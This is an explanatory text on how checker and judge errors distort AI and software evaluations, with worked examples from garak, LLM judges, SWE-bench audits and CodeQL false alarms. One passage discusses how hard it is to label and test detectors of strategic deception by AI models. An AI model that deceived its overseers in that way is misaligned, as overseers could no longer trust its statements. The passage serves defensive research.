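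The correction fails when recall and specificity add up to 100%, as they do for a coin toss, because the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 100%, small errors in either rate produce large errors in the estimate. The estimate can also be negative. If the same checker flagged only 3% of outputs, the formula would give −2.7%, which would mean that either the small number of flags is due to chance or the specificity on this output is higher than 95%.

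Spectrum bias is a less visible cause of failure because the formula will produce a plausible number even from error rates that don't apply to the output being checked. Even when the rates are right, the correction only changes the total and can't identify which flags are mistaken.

Garak's intervals for attack success rates include the detector's errors only if its recall and specificity are available, according to garak's *Reporting*. Otherwise, garak calculates the intervals as if the detector made no errors, so a detector that nobody has evaluated can produce a narrower interval than one with known faults.

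False alarms also accumulate when a scanner tries each prompt several times. Garak's hit@k measure estimates the chance that at least one of *k* replies is a hit, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model never failed but the detector wrongly flagged 5% of its replies, hit@5 would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, assuming the false alarms were independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

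### Agreement rates and rankings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, apply the same reasoning to model judges. They define a judge's bias as the difference between the average score it gives and the true average. For a judge that flags flawed output,

bias = (1 − specificity)(1 − true rate) − (1 − recall)(true rate).

In the example above, this is 4.7 − 1.3 = 3.3 percentage points (figures are rounded), the difference between the flagged 10% and the estimated 6.7%. Rearranging the equation gives the Rogan-Gladen correction.

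People usually report a judge's agreement rate, which is the share of outputs on which its verdict matches the correct label. Dorner and colleagues show that an agreement rate of 89% is compatible with a bias of up to 11 points in either direction, since the errors could all be false alarms or all be misses. If the bias can run in different directions for two models, the judge is guaranteed to rank them correctly only when their true rates differ by more than 22 points.

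Erez and colleagues calculate their uncertainty ranges by adding and subtracting the judge's disagreement rate with GPT-5.2. They call these ranges, which extend up to 33 points either way, confidence intervals. The ranges are closer to worst cases, because some of the misses and false alarms will normally cancel out.

A judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Models A and B both answer those 80 questions correctly. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so the true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B. But on those 20 questions, correct answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and the models being compared are right wherever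 the judge is right.

Real models overlap less neatly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, to supply the answers for a multiple-choice exam, the ranking of ten leading models from 2024 changed considerably but did not fully reverse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many claims about which system is safer, when based on attack success rates, compare unlike things or rest on measurements with low validity.

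### How much labelling a judge can save

If people label a random sample of the output being measured, a team can avoid relying on recall and specificity measured on other data. In prediction-powered inference, a judge scores a large number of outputs and people score a small sample. The estimate is the judge's average score plus the average difference (human minus judge) in the sample. Suppose a judge flags 10% of 10,000 outputs. In a labelled sample of 500, the judge flags 50 and people flag 35. The difference is −3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 7%.

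This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes it more variable. Dorner and colleagues ask how many human labels the method can save. The answer depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. With unlimited judge scores, the human labels can be worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times their number. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that the evaluated model gets right, *ρ*² cannot exceed one half. The judge can then do no better than double the value of each human label.

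When flaws are rare, high agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because a checker that never flags anything will usually be right. On output of which 2% is flawed, the earlier checker with 95% recall and 95% specificity has a *ρ*² of 0.25, so a team that needed 1,000 human labels without it would still need about 750 with it.

The limit applies to methods that treat the judge as a black box and give unbiased estimates. It doesn't apply if judging is so much easier than the task that the judge's verdicts are correct more often than the evaluated model's answers. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The theorem depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so replacing those old models with newer ones doesn't remove the limit.

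### Errors that depend on the output

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the same recall and specificity for all outputs, but a model judge may be more lenient towards long answers or answers from its own model family. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes estimating such biases together with the quality of the evaluated models.

Their method is a regression. In one example, a researcher and a model judge both grade answers from two models, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each grade depends on a hidden score:

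hidden score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × grader + *β*₂ × model.

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the researcher, so the difference between them is 2*β*₁. Estimated cutpoints divide the hidden scale into the ten grades. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a probability distribution for each coefficient. If nearly all of the distribution for *β*₁ lies below zero, the judge is stricter than the researcher.

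A judge's strictness does little harm to a comparison between two models if it applies equally to both. The researcher checks for favouritism by adding a term for the combination of grader and model. If the judge is harsher than the researcher towards only one of the models, that term will differ from zero and the judge's ranking may be wrong. Other terms can test for the effects of answer length or particular questions.

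All the examples use simulated data, with 100 graded answers in the simplest case. They show how the method works but not how biased real judges are. The method needs human grades for comparison, and it can only detect biases included in the regression. Its main advantage over a single agreement rate is that it can separate random disagreement from a consistent preference.

### When the label itself is in doubt

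The calculations so far assume that the labels are right, but even modest labelling errors can distort the results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and a perfect checker flags exactly those 100, but 7% of the labels in each group are wrong. The labellers then mark 93 of the flawed outputs and 63 of the acceptable ones as flawed. The checker flags only 93 of these 156 outputs, so its measured recall is 60%.

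Each output here still has a correct label, but *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers outputs for which more than one answer is reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic in one setting and harmless in another, and the instructions may not specify which setting to assume. If raters must choose "yes" or "no", their recorded choice doesn't show whether they would also have accepted the other answer.

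Suppose 70 of 100 comments are clear and 30 could reasonably receive either label. Human raters happen to label the unclear ones "no". Judge X labels every clear comment correctly but labels all the unclear ones "yes", so it agrees with the raters 70% of the time. Judge Y mislabels 15 clear comments but labels all the unclear ones "no", so it agrees 85% of the time. A team that picked the judge with the higher agreement rate would choose Y, although only Y made real mistakes.

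Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity on the public Civil Comments dataset. The judge chosen by standard agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. This single result covers only toxicity, which is unusually open to interpretation.

They suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. The team then has to decide how to treat the unclear cases. If a filter blocks everything that a fifth of raters might call toxic, its true flaw rate will be higher than if it blocks only what most of them would. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help with that decision, because it can be applied only after the team has defined a flaw.

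### Hallucinations and deception

Researchers sometimes avoid human labelling by using another proxy as the label. For example, many evaluations of detectors for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) have used ROUGE to decide whether an answer was false. ROUGE measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements and found that ROUGE had high recall but very low precision.

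Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". The correct answer "The novel Frankenstein was written by Mary Shelley in 1818" has ten words, including both reference words, so its word-overlap F1 is 0.33. The wrong answer "Percy Shelley" has one matching word out of two and scores 0.50.

As the example suggests, longer answers tend to score lower even when they are right. A detector that mainly responds to length can then appear to recognise hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple rules based on answer length could rival complex detectors. When the labels came from a model judge that agreed better with people, the measured performance of some established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. The detectors had not changed, so the earlier scores partly measured how well they predicted word overlap.

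A labeller can usually check for a hallucination by looking up the right answer. Deception is harder to label because a false statement may be a mistake or part of a role the user asked the model to play. To call the statement strategic deception, a labeller needs evidence about what the model represented as true and what the statement was meant to achieve.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently cannot confidently label enough examples as deceptive or honest to test deception detectors. Samples from a model instructed to lie can be labelled confidently, but a detector that does well on them may be responding to the instruction, and its recall on unprompted deception could be much lower. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and conclude that these are valuable but probably not sufficient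 on their own.

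## Audits of checkers already in use

Developers often use a checker for years before anyone audits its results for errors. SWE-bench, a benchmark for models that fix bugs in real software, has had several such audits. Its checker is a test suite for each task, and every suite had to pass a simple self-test before the task could enter the benchmark.

### How SWE-bench admitted its tasks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, where a user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue" and a developer answers with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. SWE-bench gives a model the issue and the code as it was before the pull request. The model writes its own change, called a patch, without ever seeing the tests from the developer's pull request. The patch counts as correct if it passes all of those tests.

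Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests, of which 11,407 had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the test files. For each of these, they ran the developer's tests on the original code and again after applying the developer's fix, known as the reference fix. They kept a task only if it installed and ran, and if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

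This is a self-test with one positive example, the original code, and one negative example, the reference fix. A suite that accepts only the reference fix would pass the self-test but raise false alarms on other correct patches. A suite that accepts any patch that removes a particular error message would also pass, but it would miss wrong patches.

### Correct patches that fail

In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) then ran a check similar to SWE-bench's original one on 493 of the 500 and dropped 44, because their tests did not go from failing to passing or did not run any line of the reference fix.

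OpenAI published a larger audit in February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found. The auditors judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for something that was not in the task description, and the other 7 had assorted problems.

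One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a code checker for Python. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of classes, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For this class, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string:

```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
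```

The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the developer's test file begins by importing it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

That name does not appear in the issue. If a model does the same work in a function called `read_type_hint`, or inside an existing function, the diagram will be right but the import will fail. Python stops before running any test in the file, so the patch fails without its behavior being tested.

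Jimenez and colleagues foresaw this fault and describe removing every task whose tests produced an import error on the original code, because nobody can be expected to guess an arbitrary name. As described, that filter should have caught the Pylint task, as should the three engineers who reviewed the task in 2024.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 audited tasks, which were chosen because o3 had trouble with them, and flawed tests are one reason for having trouble. If the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because a model can pass a flawed test if it remembers the reference fix from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly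 include, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Flawed tests therefore lower scores less for models that have seen the answers.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew this advice in July 2026, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

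This time an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for each task, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two reviews then examined only the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each one, and they found 249, or 34.1%.

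Both percentages count all 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If one in ten of those were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. The engineers formed a first opinion of each task before consulting the filter's analysis, but they could read the analysis before choosing a label, so their labels are not fully independent of the filter.

Models can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least 105 of them. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. For the remaining 36 or more, either the model must have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the engineers were too strict.

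OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks, so the company benefits if people blame the tests for the models' failures. It also used its own model's failures to choose the 138 tasks. But the finding that GPT-5.2 had seen some of the answers doesn't flatter OpenAI, and neither does retracting a recommendation after five months.

Some outside evidence from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests of every task in both benchmarks. They counted a task as too strict if both judged that its tests would reject some reasonable correct patch. This flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro.

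The screening covered all 500 Verified tasks. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of these submissions had solved. An audit of failures alone would therefore have found a far higher rate than an audit of the whole set.

On held-out tasks with known answers, the judges caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with these rates lowers the estimate for Verified only slightly, from 23.4% to about 22.5%. But the sound tasks in that test were easy to recognise, because three engineers had approved each one and nearly all the best submissions had solved it. The false-alarm rate on difficult but fair tasks could be higher. Many of the labels also came from OpenAI's reviewers in 2024, so this evidence is not entirely independent of OpenAI.

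Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, of which 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, and when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is better evidence of wrongly rejected patches than the 61% alone, although passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is correct.

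### Wrong patches that pass

Auditors who study only the tasks that models fail will seldom find overly weak tests, because models pass those. Other researchers have therefore examined the patches that SWE-bench accepted. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. One examined 251 patches from an agent using GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The other found that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), one reason is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed, so a patch that breaks something covered by another file can still pass.

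Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, reported a higher figure. They had a model write extra tests for code that the original tests did not reach, then planted faults in the reference fixes and added tests to catch the faults that the tests had missed. The 30 best submissions included 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

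The extra tests can also be too strict. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The team revised or removed those tests, but others like them may remain, so some of the 2,184 rejected patches could be correct.

The main example in *SWE-ABS* shows how hard it can be to tell whether an original test missed a flaw or a new one raises a false alarm. The task is to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion. They work if the password is already text, as in the original test, and fail if it is a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But their summary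 of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so another reviewer could say that the new test checks for something the task didn't require. The answer depends on what a Django user may reasonably put in the password setting, and running more tests can't settle that.

### CodeQL on Java projects

CodeQL's rules have no reference fix to copy, but an audit of them also found many errors, both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran CodeQL's extended set of security rules on 167 versions of Java software from 110 projects. Each version contained a publicly catalogued vulnerability. The researchers then focused on the ten rules with the most false alarms.

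Of the known vulnerabilities, 81 were of types that these rules covered. The rules detected 7 of them, a recall of 8.6%. The rule for file paths that an attacker can influence found 5 of 52, and the rule for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser, found 2 of 24. The 8.6% isn't CodeQL's overall recall, because Sajadi and colleagues chose these rules for their false alarms.

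The same ten rules raised 19,456 alarms that matched no known vulnerability. Such an alarm could still point to an unknown one, so the researchers drew 50 cases from each rule and read the code, leaving out any that looked like real vulnerabilities. They sorted the resulting 500 false alarms by main cause:

| Why the alarm was false | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The code already checked, cleaned or limited the value | 183 |
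| The code was a test, an example or a tool that attackers cannot reach | 147 |
| Only trusted people could supply the value or see the result | 138 |
| The program did release a lock that CodeQL thought it might keep | 25 |
| The value went somewhere harmless | 7 |

These counts give each rule equal weight. One rule, about user input in log files, raised 60% of all the alarms but supplied only 10% of the sample, so a developer working through CodeQL's output would see a different mix of alarms.

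In most of the 500 cases, the rule had matched its intended pattern, and the alarm was false for reasons outside the pattern. These cases are therefore mainly failures of validation, whereas most of KNighter's false alarms came from faulty checkers. In one case from Apache Kylin, a data-analysis program, text from a web request becomes part of the path of a file that the program copies. CodeQL reported this correctly, but the reviewers called it a false alarm because only administrators can send the request. A company that gives administrator rights to outside customers might well consider it a real vulnerability.

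### What the refined rules removed

Sajadi and colleagues next rewrote the rules to exclude the causes they had found. The new versions removed 409 of the 500 false alarms, or 82%. On the full set of 20,000 findings, they removed 3,158, or 16%. The gap is what one would expect after tuning rules on the 500 cases, but its size varied greatly with the cause:

| Cause the refinement targets | Removed from reviewed cases | Removed from all findings of the affected rules |
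|---|---:|---:|
| The program releases the lock | 20 of 25 | 188 of 383 (49%) |
| A number or type stays within safe limits | 32 of 35 | 114 of 463 (25%) |
| Only authorised people can run the code | 111 of 126 | 526 of 19,154 (2.7%) |
| The code checks or cleans the value | 61 of 64 | 234 of 14,988 (1.6%) |
| Only a restricted group can read the output | 19 of 28 | 85 of 15,056 (0.6%) |

A rule can express the first cause in general terms. Java programmers often release a lock in a `finally` block, which runs even after an error. The refined rule checks whether such a block releases the same lock. Half of the 50 reviewed lock alarms had this cause, and the refinement removed about half of all lock alarms, so it seems to work on new code.

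Authorisation is different because each project handles it in its own way. Its refinement mostly lists, by name, methods that the researchers had reviewed. Authorisation was a cause of 126 of the 400 reviewed alarms from the affected rules, so a refinement that recognised it in general should have removed far more than 2.7% of those rules' findings. Many of the 91 reviewed alarms that survived every refinement depended on the software's configuration or deployment, or on whom its owners trusted, which is information that the code alone doesn't contain.

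The refinements also removed true findings. CodeQL had traced 56 paths through the seven vulnerabilities it detected, and the refined rules kept 49, or 87.5%. Some of the seven lost paths ran through code that the new rules treated as tests or examples. The refinements removed 82% of the false alarms in the reviewed sample, but only 16% of all findings in the full set. Deleting 16% of findings at random would have removed about nine true paths, compared with the seven that the refinements removed. The comparison is rough, because 56 paths from seven vulnerabilities are far from independent, but it gives little reason to think that the refinements are selective outside the reviewed sample. It is also unknown how many undiscovered vulnerabilities they hide.

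Adapting the rules to each project may work better. Sajadi and colleagues gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, another 50 false alarms and asked them to change the rules to remove them. With the earlier refinements as templates, Codex succeeded on 28 and Claude Code on 31. Without the templates, each succeeded on 14. An attempt counted as a success if the new rule ran and the alarm disappeared, so these results don't show whether the new rules miss true findings that the old ones caught.

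### Errors that users reported

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, collected 350 errors in PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube that people had reported by October 2022 and developers had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 270 were false alarms and 80 were misses.

The most common cause was a case the rule's author had not considered (125 errors, 36%). For example, one SonarQube rule recognised one library's mark for values that may be empty, but not another library's equivalent mark. In 101 errors (29%), the rule did not handle some feature of Java or one of its libraries, often because the feature was newer than the rule. Another 51 (15%) came from the shared code that works out types or follows values through a program. Only 21 (6%) came from a mistaken description of what the rule should find. In one of these, PMD's developers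 had confused a task that a thread can run with the thread itself, and their rule warned about both.

How Cui and colleagues selected the errors affects all of these shares. Users see false alarms but notice a miss only if they already know about the flaw, so SonarQube's 100 false alarms and 3 misses don't show that it rarely misses flaws. The selection also included only errors that developers had fixed. This left out problems they had confirmed but decided would take too much work to fix, such as some limits of SonarQube's analysis engine, so the shared machinery probably causes more than 15% of errors. Mistaken ideas about the flaw may also cause more than 6%, since a developer who holds the mistaken idea is likely to close the complaint without changing the rule.

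### Reviewing the cases that look fine

Someone who plants faults or writes examples has to imagine the problem first, while an audit of real cases can find problems that few people would think of. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the developer's pull request fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The engineers found this mismatch by reading real tasks alongside real failures. An audit can also reveal who is affected, as with the Kylin alarm, which concerned only administrators.

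Reading cases takes time, so auditors usually start with suspicious ones, and then they can find only the kinds of error that look suspicious. Adding a random sample of the rest would help a good deal. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had also reviewed a random 60 of the 362 Verified tasks that o3 solved consistently and found no flaws. The 95% upper bound on the share of flawed tasks among the 362 would be about 5%, or 18 tasks, so the total number of flawed tasks in the benchmark would be between 82 and about 100 of the 500. Finding three flawed tasks in the sample would have suggested about 18 among the 362.
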